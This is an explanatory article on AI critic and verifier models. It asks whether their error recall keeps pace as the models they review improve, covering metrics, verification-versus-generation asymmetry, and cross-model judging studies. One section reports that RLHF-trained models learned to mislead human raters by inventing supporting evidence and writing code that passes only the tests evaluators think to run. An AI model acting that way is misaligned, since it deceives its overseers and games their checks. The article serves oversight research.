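# Do AI critics keep finding errors as the models they review grow stronger?

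## What does an error-finding critic do, and what would it mean to keep pace?

An error-finding critic is a language model that reads a task and another model's answer, then writes a critique describing what is wrong with the answer and where. Reinforcement learning researchers call the model under review the policy; some papers call it the generator or the actor. Developers use critics during training to help decide which outputs to reward, and afterwards to help people check finished work before anyone relies on it. Code review is the largest use so far. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that by October 2025 OpenAI's reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) a day from outside the company.

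An example shows the format. The task was to write a Python function that opens a file, but only if the file sits inside the directory `/safedir`. ChatGPT's solution worked out the full path of the requested file and then tested it with this line:

`if not absolute_file_path.startswith(absolute_safe_dir):`

In an example from OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), CriticGPT, a critic that OpenAI trained that year, quoted the line and commented on it. It correctly explained that comparing the opening characters of a path is insecure, because a user can get past the test with a symlink (a file that points to another location) or with a directory whose name starts the same way. For example, the program would open `/safedir_old/passwords.txt` because that path starts with `/safedir`. The critic also recommended a different function, `os.path.commonpath`, which fixes the problem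 with directory names but does nothing by itself about symlinks.

Other models, called verifiers, give only a verdict of right or wrong, so a person who doubts the verdict has nothing to inspect. A critique gives that person a passage to look at and a reason to test. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, argued for critics on the grounds that confirming a bug someone has pointed out takes less work than finding it. Sometimes the saving is small. Trębacz, in a talk titled *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, recalled dismissing a reviewer's comments on old code as wrong, then discovering after an hour of investigating that the reviewer had been right.

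### Why people need the help

Most chat models go through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People rate or compare outputs, developers train a reward model to predict those ratings, and the chat model is then trained to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. If raters cannot see an error, training does not push the model to stop making it. The model may even learn to make errors that raters miss. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) gave this danger as the reason for building critics.

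Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens under ordinary training. They hired 35 people to judge answers about long reading passages, with three minutes per answer, and ten students with Python experience to judge programs, with ten minutes per program and permission to run the code. The evaluators judged outputs from the same models before and after RLHF. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the setup, while correctness barely changed. On questions the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41% to 65% in one reading setup and by 18 percentage points in programming. The trained models had learned, for example, to invent supporting evidence and to write programs that passed the few simple tests an evaluator would think to run.

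The models were small and the judges were hurried, so the exact percentages should not be applied to current systems. But the same mechanism can occur with larger models and more careful judges, whenever what looks correct to someone with limited time differs from what is correct.

A critic is supposed to narrow that gap. Saunders and colleagues asked people to find a flaw that a writer had deliberately hidden in a summary, and 27% succeeded without help, while 45% succeeded with model-written critiques.

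### Measuring a critic

Suppose a policy produces 1,000 outputs and 200 of them are faulty. A critic flags 160 of the faulty outputs and 80 of the 800 sound ones.

- Its **error recall** is 80%: it flagged 160 of 200 faulty outputs.
- Its **false alarm rate** is 10%: it flagged 80 of 800 sound outputs.
- Its **precision** is 67%: of its 240 flags, 160 were right.

These numbers have different denominators and are easy to confuse. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that engineers mark less than 1% of the tool's findings as incorrect. This figure measures precision, because its denominator is the tool's own findings. It doesn't measure the false alarm rate, which is how much sound code the tool flags, or how many bugs the tool misses.

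The same definitions apply to individual steps of a long solution. Let Y be the set of faulty steps and F the set of steps the critic flags. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) define recall as |F ∩ Y| / |Y| and precision as |F ∩ Y| / |F|, summing the counts over all proofs before dividing.

Establishing what is in Y is the most laborious part. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) took more than 500 hours of expert labour to grade 1,860 steps in 200 solutions to competition mathematics problems. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) searched software project histories for bugs that people had confirmed and fixed, and traced each one to the pull request that introduced it. Recall on a list built this way covers only errors that someone eventually noticed. Both collections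 hold natural errors, which the author of the work made unintentionally. Researchers can also insert errors deliberately. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) used paid contractors to do this, which guarantees a known answer, but the inserted errors may not resemble those a model makes by itself.

Recall is also cheap to inflate. A critic that flags everything has perfect recall and no value. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques which made more claims caught more bugs and also contained more invented ones. For deployed code review, Trębacz and colleagues wanted findings that maximize

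P(correct) × (cost saved) − (cost of checking) − P(incorrect) × (cost of a false alarm).

By that reasoning, they gave up some recall, because developers ignore a reviewer that raises too many false alarms. For checks during training, they accepted more false alarms in exchange for higher recall. A rise in recall therefore means little unless we also know how false alarms changed.

**Error localization** means naming the step, line or passage where the error lies. Yang and colleagues examined runs of six frontier models and found that the model opened the file containing the bug in 95.6% of runs, commented on that file in 80.2%, and identified the bug in 56.2%. A score for whole answers hides such differences, because a critic that objects to a sound step in a faulty proof still gets credit for rejecting the proof. A critic can also find the right step but misunderstand the error. *Self-Evolving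 Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a critic that picked out the same faulty step as the human annotators in a problem about handshakes, but misunderstood the mistake and changed the answer to 22 when it should have been 12. Some errors have no single location, because the fault lies in how distant parts of a program fit together.

Papers use different terminology, which can reverse the meaning of a result. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studies verifiers and treats a correct answer as the "positive" case, so its true negative rate is error recall. Pandit and colleagues follow the same convention, but Barkallah and colleagues, who use the same Hard2Verify benchmark, count an error as positive.

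| Work | "Positive" means | Error recall appears as | A "false positive" is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | correct | true negative rate | a missed error |
| Pandit and colleagues | correct | true negative rate | a missed error |
| Wen and colleagues | correct | 100% minus the false positive rate | a missed error |
| Barkallah and colleagues | contains an error | recall | a false alarm |

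### Three things that "keeping pace" can mean

Trębacz describes the goal as making sure that people's ability to verify code grows as quickly as AI's ability to produce it. That is a fair description of what people want from critics, but asking whether a critic itself keeps pace could mean any of three comparisons, and a study can make one without settling the others.

*Does one fixed critic find fewer errors as policies improve?* Here the critic stays the same and the policy changes. Zhou and colleagues tested this by having each of 15 models judge answers from all 15. Developers face the same question when they keep training a policy against a critic that no longer receives updates, or when they upgrade a coding model but keep the old reviewer.

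One way to compare critics is to count the errors they find in the same outputs. On 1,000 review tasks from open-source projects, Yang and colleagues found that the share of known bugs named in a reviewer's top five comments rose from 47.7% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 71.9% with Claude Opus 5, between February and July 2026. This gain matters to anyone choosing a reviewer, but it is weaker evidence that critics are keeping pace with the models they review, because the bugs stayed the same while the critics improved.

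A matched-strength comparison tests whether a critic keeps finding a policy's errors as both improve. Each policy is paired with a critic of equal strength, often the same model. In OpenAI's coding system, according to Trębacz and colleagues, the same underlying model writes and reviews the code. They expect both abilities to rise together but acknowledge that they have no clean, direct measure of whether the reviewer keeps its advantage.

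An invented example shows how much the answers can differ. A weak and a strong critic each review a weak and a strong policy, and false alarms are assumed to stay constant throughout. Each cell gives the critic's error recall.

| | Weak policy's errors | Strong policy's errors |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak critic** | 70% | 30% |
| **Strong critic** | 90% | 65% |

Each critic's recall falls as the policy gets stronger, from 70% to 30% for the weak critic and from 90% to 65% for the strong one, as the rows show. Within each column, the strong critic has higher recall than the weak one, by 20 points on the weak policy and 35 on the strong policy. When critic and policy strengthen together, recall falls along the diagonal from 70% for the weak pair to 65% for the strong pair. Critics therefore lose a little ground, even though the strong critic is better than the weak one on both policies.

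If the 65% were 80% instead, the strong critic would still do worse on the strong policy than on the weak one, and it would still beat the weak critic on both. But the diagonal would now rise from 70% to 80%, so the matched critic would do better as both models grew stronger. In both versions, the weak critic scores 40 points lower on the strong policy than on the weak one. Switching to the strong critic then raises the score by 35 points in the original grid and 50 in the altered one. Whether the matched critic keeps pace therefore depends on the size of both effects, measured on the same scale, and not just on their direction.

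Saunders and colleagues built a real grid of this kind, using models of increasing capability to both write and critique summaries. Each cell held a slightly different quantity, the share of flawed answers for which people judged the critique helpful. Larger models' answers were harder to critique, but larger models were still better at critiquing their own answers, as in the altered grid. The study covered one summarization task with 2022 models, and the team saw no strong reason to think the trend was fundamental.

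### Rarer errors and subtler errors

In its 2024 account of CriticGPT, OpenAI said that ChatGPT was becoming more accurate and its mistakes more subtle. These changes pose separate problems for a critic, and either can occur without the other.

The earlier critic had 80% error recall and a 10% false alarm rate. If the policy improves until only 20 of its 1,000 outputs are faulty, and the remaining errors are no harder to spot, the critic still catches 80% of them, missing 4 where it used to miss 40. But it now raises 16 true flags and 98 false ones, so about one flag in seven points to a real error, and the way to raise that share is to reduce false alarms.

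Subtler errors directly reduce recall. The experiment by Wen and colleagues comes close to isolating this effect in human judges. Wrong answers stayed about as common after RLHF, but people caught fewer of them. Reducing false alarms would not have helped those judges notice the errors they were overlooking.

The percentages in the grid reflect how subtle the errors are, but not how many there are. Suppose the weak policy makes 200 errors in 1,000 outputs and the strong policy makes 20. With the original figures, recall for a critic as strong as the policy falls from 70% to 65%, while the number of uncaught errors falls from 60 to 7.

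## Does the ability to criticize grow as fast as the ability to produce?

Saunders and colleagues argued in 2022 that recognizing an error is easier than avoiding one. They were answering the objection that a model able to understand a flaw in its own answer could presumably have avoided it. If they are right, a critic has an advantage over an equally strong model whose answers it reviews. That advantage could shrink or grow as both improve. Researchers have since measured it in several ways, and the results differ by task.

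### Why checking might be easier

Computer scientists have an exact version of the idea. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is, roughly, the class whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe the two classes differ, which would mean that some problems are slow to solve even though a proposed solution is quick to check.

Saunders and colleagues used one such problem, 3-SAT, as a test task. The model receives a logical formula made of short clauses and must set each variable to true or false so that every clause holds. With nine variables there are 512 possible settings, and each extra variable doubles that number. In one example, the proposed answer set g to true and both f and a to false, but the formula contained the clause "not g, or f, or a", which is false for those values. A critic can show that the whole answer is wrong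 by naming this clause, and a reader can confirm it by checking three values.

Approving an answer takes more work than rejecting it, because the critic has to check every clause of the formula. Once it has done so, it can be certain the answer is correct. An essay or a large program has no complete list of things to check, so a reader who finds no error can't be sure that none exists.

Jan Leike, one of Saunders's co-authors at OpenAI, thought the principle applied well beyond formal problems. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike (2022) proposed that AI systems do much of the research on AI safety while people concentrate on evaluating it. That plan depends on research being easier to evaluate than to produce. Leike noted that spectators can tell who is winning a game they could never play well, and buyers can compare smartphones they could never build.

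Leike's most detailed example was peer review at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. Writing a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours and four reviews take about 12 hours in total, yet separate committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject a paper. That rate is less impressive than it sounds, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time, and committees can also agree when both overlook the same mistake.

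Leike also listed exceptions. Writing your own signature is easier than judging whether a signature is genuine. Buyers of nutritional supplements can't test them without a laboratory, and many of those on the market are poor. A reviewer who isn't allowed to run a suspicious program might find it easier to rewrite the program than to find a flaw hidden in it.

Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, sorted tasks by how much effort checking takes. A completed Sudoku takes moments to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes as long as adding them. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and testing whether a new diet improves health takes years, even though inventing one takes a minute. Wei also observed that people can make checking easier by preparing an answer key or a thorough set of tests in advance. A critic usually works without that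 help, because if a full answer key existed, a simple comparison would be enough.

### The case against a general rule

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that citing NP to show that checking is easier than solving is close to circular. NP is defined as the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the analogy shows only that checking is easier than solving when checking is already easy. For other problems, checking can be harder. For example, anyone can write a program that eventually stops running, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will stop.

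Commenters replied that a buyer doesn't need to judge every possible program, because they can reject one that may never stop and ask for one that obviously does. This works as long as nothing pushes the producer towards outputs that look fine but aren't. Training can do this without any intent to deceive. A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, another of Leike's proposals, objected that rewarding research for looking promising to a reviewer also rewards research that fools the reviewer. Wen and colleagues found this kind of effect under ordinary RLHF.

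The discussion under Wentworth's post then turned to software security, which is closer to a critic's job. One commenter accepted that it is extremely hard to tell whether code has a vulnerability, but argued that a correct claim about a particular vulnerability is easy to confirm. The commenter had looked at entries from a contest for deceptively harmful code, and thought laypeople could recognize the trick fairly quickly once someone pointed it out. Another commenter asked where this process ends, since people can confirm and fix every problem an AI reports and still have no good reason to believe that none remain.

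Both commenters are right, because a person reading a critique has one claim to check, while the critic writing it has to find the flaw among all the things that could be wrong. A report of "no problems found" is only as reliable as the search behind it. The asymmetry is therefore a good reason to give people critiques, but a weaker reason to expect critics to keep pace with the models they review.

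In a later post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth wrote that delegating alignment research to AI would make total sense if verification were generally easy. But even if checking work stays easier than producing it at every level of ability, models could improve faster at producing, for instance because developers focus most of their training on that.

### The first scaling study

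Saunders and colleagues fine-tuned five language models of increasing capability. The models differed in their pretraining data, so the team ranked them by how well they predicted human-written examples after fine-tuning, rather than by size. Below, "larger" means higher in that ranking.

The main task was topic-based summarization, or summarizing one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting. OpenAI's contractors wrote more than 6,000 questions and summaries about short stories, Wikipedia entries and web articles. They also wrote critiques of the models' summaries and judged whether the models' own critiques were valid and helpful. Each model learned to summarize and criticize together, so that it could use whatever it had learned as a summarizer when writing critiques. In a typical case, a summary described the setting of a story as a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out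 that the setting was a video game.

In the resulting grid, self-critique improved with scale even though larger models' summaries were harder to criticize, partly because contractors found flaws in fewer of them. Contractors found nothing to criticize in under 15% of the weakest models' summaries, compared with over 30% of the strongest models'. But even when contractors had found a flaw in a summary, critics gave helpful critiques less often if a larger model had written it.

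The team relied on what people noticed to establish which summaries were flawed, which is a weakness. In a separate experiment, people working alone criticized 54% of the strongest model's summaries, and people who saw model-written critiques criticized 78%. A score restricted to flaws that people found alone therefore leaves out many of the subtle ones. The upward trend in self-critique also appeared when people judged critiques of all the summaries, which makes it more believable, although flaws that neither the person nor the critic noticed still went uncounted.

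The experiment with planted flaws avoids part of this problem because the contractors who hid each flaw also recorded what it was. Other contractors then listed every fault they could find, either alone or with eight critiques from the strongest model. The critiques raised their success rate from 27% to 45%, and each rate has a standard error of about 5 points.

People with help also wrote more valid critiques per summary, 0.96 compared with 0.62. About the same share of their critiques was valid (71% with help, 73% without), so they did not find more simply by accepting bad suggestions. They still missed more than half of the planted flaws. The experiment shows that critiques help, but it can't show how that help changes as policies and critics improve, because people wrote the planted flaws and only one critic took part.

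There are reasons for caution about the scaling trend, which was less consistent on four artificial tasks, including 3-SAT. The training data contained more critiques of larger models' outputs than of smaller ones', which could have favoured the larger critics, although the team thought this effect was minimal. The models had also learned only by imitating human examples. Saunders and colleagues did not know whether the trend would hold if both the writer and the critic were trained with reinforcement learning, which leaves a serious gap in the evidence about today's chat models.

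### What a model can detect and what it can explain

A model may give a faulty answer a low score and still be unable to say what is wrong with it. To measure this shortfall, Saunders and colleagues compared the same model's ability to generate answers, tell good ones from bad, and criticize them, all on one scale. They used a "best-of-2" test, in which the model's judgement decides which of two answers to keep.

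- **Generation (G):** Take one answer from the model and measure its quality.
- **Discrimination (D):** Take two answers to the same question. The model estimates how likely each one is to contain a flaw. Keep the answer with the lower estimate and measure its quality.
- **Critique (C):** Take two answers, and have the model write a critique of each. A person judges whether each critique is valid and how serious the flaw is. Keep the answer with the less serious flaw and measure its quality.

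An invented example illustrates the gaps. Suppose a model answers half of all questions correctly and makes two independent attempts at each. Both attempts are right 25% of the time, both are wrong 25% of the time, and one is right and the other wrong the remaining 50% of the time. Choosing between the attempts affects accuracy only in these mixed pairs. If the model's flaw estimates lead to the right answer in 80% of mixed pairs, the chosen answer is correct 25% + 40% = 65% of the time. If its critiques lead to the right answer in 70% of them, the chosen answer is correct 25% + 35% = 60% of the time.

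The generator-discriminator gap is then 15 points (65 − 50), and the generator-critique gap is 10 points (60 − 50). The remaining 5 points are the critique-discriminator gap, the improvement the model could achieve by scoring answers but not by explaining what was wrong with them.

In the real experiments, choosing among answers by flaw estimates or critiques beat taking a single answer, except on tasks that a model could not do at all. The critique-discriminator gap varied much more across tasks. It was positive for summaries and 3-SAT, where models could detect more flaws than they explained, and negative for six-digit addition and reading-comprehension questions. As models grew, the gap stayed about the same on summaries and may have shrunk on most of the artificial tasks, but it moved in the opposite direction on the reading questions.

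The gap can be negative, with a model seeming to explain errors it can't detect, because the critique test includes an outside judge. On the artificial tasks, a program with access to the right answer discarded invalid critiques, so a model could guess at a flaw without being penalized if the guess was wrong. The flaw estimates were not filtered this way.

A positive gap is also ambiguous. Saunders and colleagues suggested that a model might recognize the writing style of a contractor whose summaries were often poor, and mark a summary down for that reason, without having noticed any flaw to describe in a critique.

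Leike was surprised by how small the gap was between the flaws models can detect and the flaws they report. He considered this a good sign, but it worried him that the gap did not shrink as models got larger.

In the 2022 study, the team also used critiques to choose among up to eight answers. The benefit did not appear to grow with model size, and choosing among eight may have worked worse than choosing among four, even though larger models had written more helpful critiques of their own work. This may be because people counted trivial critiques as helpful. In one sample, they approved a critique of a political summary which pointed out that "principals" should be "principles". The correction is right but helps little in deciding which of two summaries is more accurate.

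In the study's revision experiments, critiques helped larger models improve their summaries but did little for small ones. However, larger models seemed to do at least as well when they wrote several revisions without any critique and kept the one they rated best.

### Small models that can answer but not check

The 2022 study left open whether critique improves steadily with scale or appears only above some level of capability. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Critique Ability of Large Language Models*, found signs of such a threshold. They collected 780,000 answers to math problems, programming tasks and general questions from Google's PaLM-2 models in five sizes, and chose about 3,000 as a test. Models then had to analyse each answer and label it correct or incorrect. Only large models did notably better than guessing, and even the strongest struggled to judge their own answers.

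One example suggests when self-criticism can work. Razors cost $4 for a pack of four, the second pack is free, and the buyer has a $2 coupon. The largest PaLM-2 model counted the price of both packs and arrived at 75 cents per razor. When prompted to criticize that answer, the same model accounted for the free pack and correctly calculated 25 cents. Over repeated attempts at this problem, the right answer came up almost as often as the most common wrong one. The model could solve the problem, but not reliably, so reviewing its answer had a fair chance of exposing the mistake. A mistake caused by missing knowledge would be harder to catch this way.

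Luo and colleagues deliberately made the test hard. They picked wrong answers that a model gave often, or faulty programs that passed most of their tests, and they favoured questions that models answered inconsistently. Smaller models might do better on more obvious errors, so the threshold partly reflects the choice of test.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, found a threshold with a different method and then measured what happens above it. A model wrote 128 answers to each question and then scored every one. The team discarded the answers with low scores and compared the accuracy of the rest with the accuracy of the full set. They called the difference the generation-verification gap:

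gap = accuracy after filtering − accuracy before filtering.

Some small models, such as the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, solved some math problems, but almost no scoring method for filtering their answers improved their results. They could produce correct answers without being able to tell which ones were correct, the reverse of what we would expect from the NP analogy.

For models above the threshold, the trend depends on how one measures the gap. A policy that is already 99% accurate can gain at most one point from filtering. Song and colleagues therefore also calculated a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the room left for improvement. Suppose filtering raises one model's accuracy from 50% to 60% on every question and a stronger model's from 90% to 93%. The absolute gap falls from 10 points to 3, but the relative gap rises from 20% to 30% because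 filtering removes a larger share of the stronger model's errors.

On two sets of math problems, the relative gap rose steadily with the computation used in pretraining, at least when models reasoned before giving a score. The absolute gap showed no such trend. In one comparison, Alibaba's Qwen-2 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters gained 2.8, 2.0 and 2.1 points, respectively.

The relative gap is the better measure of whether checking keeps up with production, because it adjusts for errors becoming rarer. By that measure, checking improved faster than production on math problems. But the measure combines error recall with false alarms, and a model can do well on it by scoring answers accurately, even if it can't explain what is wrong with them.

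Song and colleagues also varied the generator and the verifier separately, much as in Saunders's grid. The gain from filtering rose with the verifier's size and fell with the generator's. They attributed the fall to larger generators making errors that were harder to detect. That may be true, but they measured absolute gains, which tend to fall anyway when a better generator leaves fewer errors to remove. Zhou and colleagues later avoided this problem by measuring error recall only on wrong answers.

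The results on trivia and Sudoku show how much the task matters. The Sudoku puzzles were small, with four rows and four columns.

| Qwen-2 model | Trivia accuracy | Gain from filtering | Sudoku accuracy | Gain from filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 13.9% | 0.0 points | 0.6% | 0.0 points |
| 7 billion parameters | 29.1% | 0.8 points | 2.1% | −0.1 points |
| 72 billion parameters | 41.5% | 0.3 points | 8.8% | 17.0 points |

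Models got much better at answering trivia, but self-checking remained almost useless. Song and colleagues reasoned that a model either has the relevant fact or lacks it, so checking adds little. On Sudoku, filtering roughly tripled the largest model's accuracy and did nothing for the others. Sudoku's rules make answers easy to check in principle, but the smaller models apparently could not do it. The team suspected that pretraining data contains many examples of people checking math but few of people checking Sudoku. If so, a critic's ability depends on its training as well as on how easy the task is to check.

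Training can also remove the head start. Song and colleagues repeatedly trained Qwen-1.5 models on answers that had passed the models' own checks. Accuracy rose, but after two or three rounds the gap was close to zero at every model size they tried. Once a model has learned all it can from its own checks, those checks no longer help separate its right answers from its wrong ones. The answers also became less varied, possibly because the models had settled on wrong answers they could not recognize as wrong.

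### Facts that models can check before they can recall

Newer work complicates the result on trivia. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the name of a cure for a fictional disease, and tested them throughout training. The models learned to confirm or reject a proposed answer before they could supply it themselves. The gap between the two abilities usually closed as the models saw a fact more often, although it never closed in one small model. When training moved on to unrelated facts, the models lost the ability to produce the old answers much faster than the ability to check them.

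Davidson and colleagues found the same order in OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 when they tested the models on stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. GPT 5.4 was right 50% of the time when asked for the final score of a basketball game from around 2013. When given a proposed score to check, it accepted correct scores 80% of the time and rejected incorrect ones 88% of the time. This advantage in checking was temporary, since the models could neither recall nor check obscure facts and could do both for well-covered ones.

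These results are compatible with the near-zero gap that Song and colleagues found on trivia, because the two teams had models check different kinds of answers. Davidson and colleagues supplied the answers, including correct ones that the model could not have produced, while Song and colleagues had models check only their own. If a model never produces the right answer, its ability to recognize that answer doesn't help the filter. It also finds its own wrong answers plausible, so they should be harder for it to reject than wrong answers that someone else made up. A critic reviewing its own policy is in the situation that Song and colleagues tested.

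The models had a more specific weakness with updated facts. After Davidson and colleagues replaced an invented fact with a new version, the models gave the new answer when asked but still accepted the old one as correct. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 had a milder form of the problem with weekly music charts. They were less likely to reject a song that had held a given position in a neighbouring week than a random top-ten song. A critic with this weakness would tend to miss outdated information, even when it could give the current answer itself.

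Giving the models more time to reason did not close the gap between checking and recalling facts. It made GPT 5.4 more likely to accept both correct and incorrect statements. Model size mattered more. In both families the gap was wider in the smaller versions, which are made by distillation (training a small model on a larger one's outputs). These versions lost more of the ability to reject incorrect statements than of the ability to accept correct ones. Distilling a small critic from a large one may therefore reduce error recall first.

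## Are stronger models' errors harder to find?

A fixed critic could miss more errors as the model it reviews improves, simply because the errors become subtler. In the most thorough test of this so far, Zhou and colleagues had 15 models solve the same problems and then judge one another's answers. As verifiers, the models wrote out their reasoning, but only their verdict of correct or incorrect counted.

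### Fifteen models judge one another

Fourteen of the fifteen models were open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, and the other was OpenAI's GPT-4o. They worked on 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 college-level knowledge questions and 901 language-reasoning questions, such as whether a conclusion follows from a short passage. Each model answered every problem 64 times. An answer counted as correct if its final result matched the answer key, which the verifiers never saw.

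To compare policies fairly, Zhou and colleagues measured error recall only on problems that every policy had got wrong at least once. A strong policy nearly always gets easy problems right, so most of its wrong answers come from hard ones, while a weak policy gets both easy and hard problems wrong. For each problem, they picked one wrong answer at random from each policy, so that every policy contributed the same number of wrong answers to the same problems. They repeated the draw eight times and averaged the results.

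On mathematics, the verifier Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Error recall, the share of wrong answers a verifier rejects, fell similarly in all three subject areas and for nearly every verifier. The verifiers also accepted slightly more of the strong models' correct answers, so they were partly just more likely to accept any answer from a strong model. But they already accepted most correct answers from weak models, and the drop in error recall was much larger than this increase.

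If a verifier rejects only 17% of wrong answers, its approval is weak evidence that an answer is correct. Suppose a model is wrong 20% of the time and the verifier accepts all of its correct answers. About 17% of the accepted answers are then wrong, compared with 20% of all answers.

Error recall also fell as policies got stronger with a larger verifier, Qwen3-235B, and with two reasoning models, which think at length before giving a verdict. The reasoning models' recall appears to have ended at middling levels, not the very low ones seen elsewhere. The policies themselves answered without extended reasoning. They date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact percentages don't carry over to current models.

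Because only the verdicts counted, the verifiers may have been able to explain fewer errors than these recall figures suggest.

### Why a strong model's mistake gets through

In one example from the study, the problem is to find the probability that two people who each pick one of the first six primes (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13) at random get an even sum. There are 36 combinations. The sum is even if both people pick odd primes (25 combinations) or both pick 2 (one combination), so the probability is 26/36, or 13/18.

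Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly and noted that the sum is odd when only one person picks 2. It added those ten combinations to the total anyway and concluded that the sum is always even. Qwen2.5-72B spotted the contradiction, rejected the answer and worked out the correct one.

GPT-4o made a different mistake by claiming at the start that both numbers must be odd, which overlooks the pair of 2s. It then calculated 25/36 without further error. Qwen2.5-72B repeated the false claim in its own explanation and accepted the answer. Qwen had solved the same problem correctly when reviewing Llama's attempt, so it had the knowledge but followed GPT-4o's argument instead of working out the answer itself.

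Zhou and colleagues think that weak models typically contradict themselves, while strong ones carry an early mistake through an otherwise coherent argument. When the team told a verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, to solve the problem itself before reading the answer critically, its error recall still fell as the models it reviewed got stronger.

In a larger-scale check for the same pattern, GPT-4.1-mini searched the policies' wrong answers for self-contradictions, basic slips in arithmetic or facts, and missing final answers. It found fewer of these surface-level errors in stronger policies' answers. This supports the explanation, but GPT-4.1-mini was itself a fixed critic. If stronger policies' contradictions are also harder to find, it would have missed more of them, making the decline look steeper than it is.

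*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) avoids that problem because the researchers inserted the errors themselves. They altered chains of reasoning about images and asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whether each chain contained an error and of what type. The models detected 70–94% of contradictions but only 30–68% of omissions (missing premises). Human readers also found omissions hardest to spot. GPT-4o's forgotten pair of 2s was an omission too. If a policy learns to stop contradicting itself but still leaves things out, error recall will fall even though the critic is as good as before.

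It is less clear that errors shift this way as models improve. *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark based on theoretical physics research, sorted models' mistakes by type. When models tried to reproduce existing results, 20 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 31 errors were incomplete answers, compared with 4 of 54 for the weaker Kimi K2.6, which mostly made conceptual and calculation errors. But on the benchmark's discovery tasks, only 7 of the 21 errors GPT-5.6 Sol made without tools were incomplete answers. An answer that leaves out a required result may also be easy to catch.

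Physicists have described a similar difference between recent models. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave five AI agents 50 unpublished research calculations. They judged the errors of Anthropic's Opus 5.5 subtle and some of the weaker agents' errors obvious to an expert. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, for example, applied formulas that hold in five dimensions to a four-dimensional problem. One of Opus's errors was misjudging how fast an infinite series converges. Opus failed only four problems when it had web access, so this impression rests on few cases.

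### Are the problems harder, or the errors?

Zhou and colleagues compared policies on the same problems and largely ruled out the possibility that verifiers miss strong policies' errors because those errors occur on problems that are hard to judge. They also found that ordinary verifiers' error recall had no consistent relationship with problem difficulty.

Difficulty mattered more for false alarms. In one of the hardest problems, two people each have a bag of five balls of different colours, with the same colours in both bags. One moves a random ball into the other's bag, and then the other moves a random ball back. The probability that the two bags end up with the same contents is 1/3. A small Qwen model got this right, but GPT-4o, the verifier, calculated 1/5 and rejected the answer because it didn't match. On hard problems, GPT-4o made this kind of mistake in 39% of its false alarms.

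The two reasoning verifiers caught more errors on easier problems, so problem difficulty can't be ignored. If a study uses such verifiers without comparing models on matched problems, the effect of harder problems could be mistaken for the effect of subtler errors.

### When the answer key is wrong

Matching the problems creates another difficulty, because mistakes in the answer key can make a strong policy's errors look harder to find. Suppose the key gives 40 for a problem whose true answer is 42. A strong policy answers 42, and the study marks it wrong. A good verifier accepts 42, so the study records a missed error. A weak policy answers 17, the verifier rejects it, and the study records a successful catch. Error recall is lower for the strong policy, although the verifier judged both answers correctly.

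Keeping only problems that every policy has failed at least once lets through problems with faulty answer keys, because even a perfect policy would be marked wrong on them. Problems with correct keys are removed once any policy always solves them. The remaining set is therefore likely to contain a larger share of faulty keys than the original benchmarks did.

Faulty answer keys are common enough to matter. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) rechecked examples from fifteen popular benchmarks in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* and found pervasive errors. About 5% of GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems that Zhou and colleagues also used, was faulty. On most of the benchmarks, faulty labels could account for more than half of the models' apparent failures. Models still made real mistakes after the corrections, even on elementary word problems. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks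 with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that benchmarks also inherit wrong answers from the datasets they are built on.

A large share of the best models' "errors" can be false. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) compared 103 image classification models and found that 42–48% of the five most accurate models' mistakes were on images with suspect labels.

In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists examined questions from three benchmarks on which every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol had been scored as wrong. They attributed 148 of the 152 cases to faults in the question, the reference solution or the grading, and only four to the model. In one case, a grading program gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the answer key had √6P/18, which is the same quantity.

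Experts who write their own answer keys can make mistakes too. Chandra and colleagues at first thought that GPT-6 Astra had failed several more of their problems than it had. They then found subtle errors in the experts' solutions, and after the experts corrected them, Astra's answers turned out to be right. A critic that approved those answers would at first have seemed to be missing errors.

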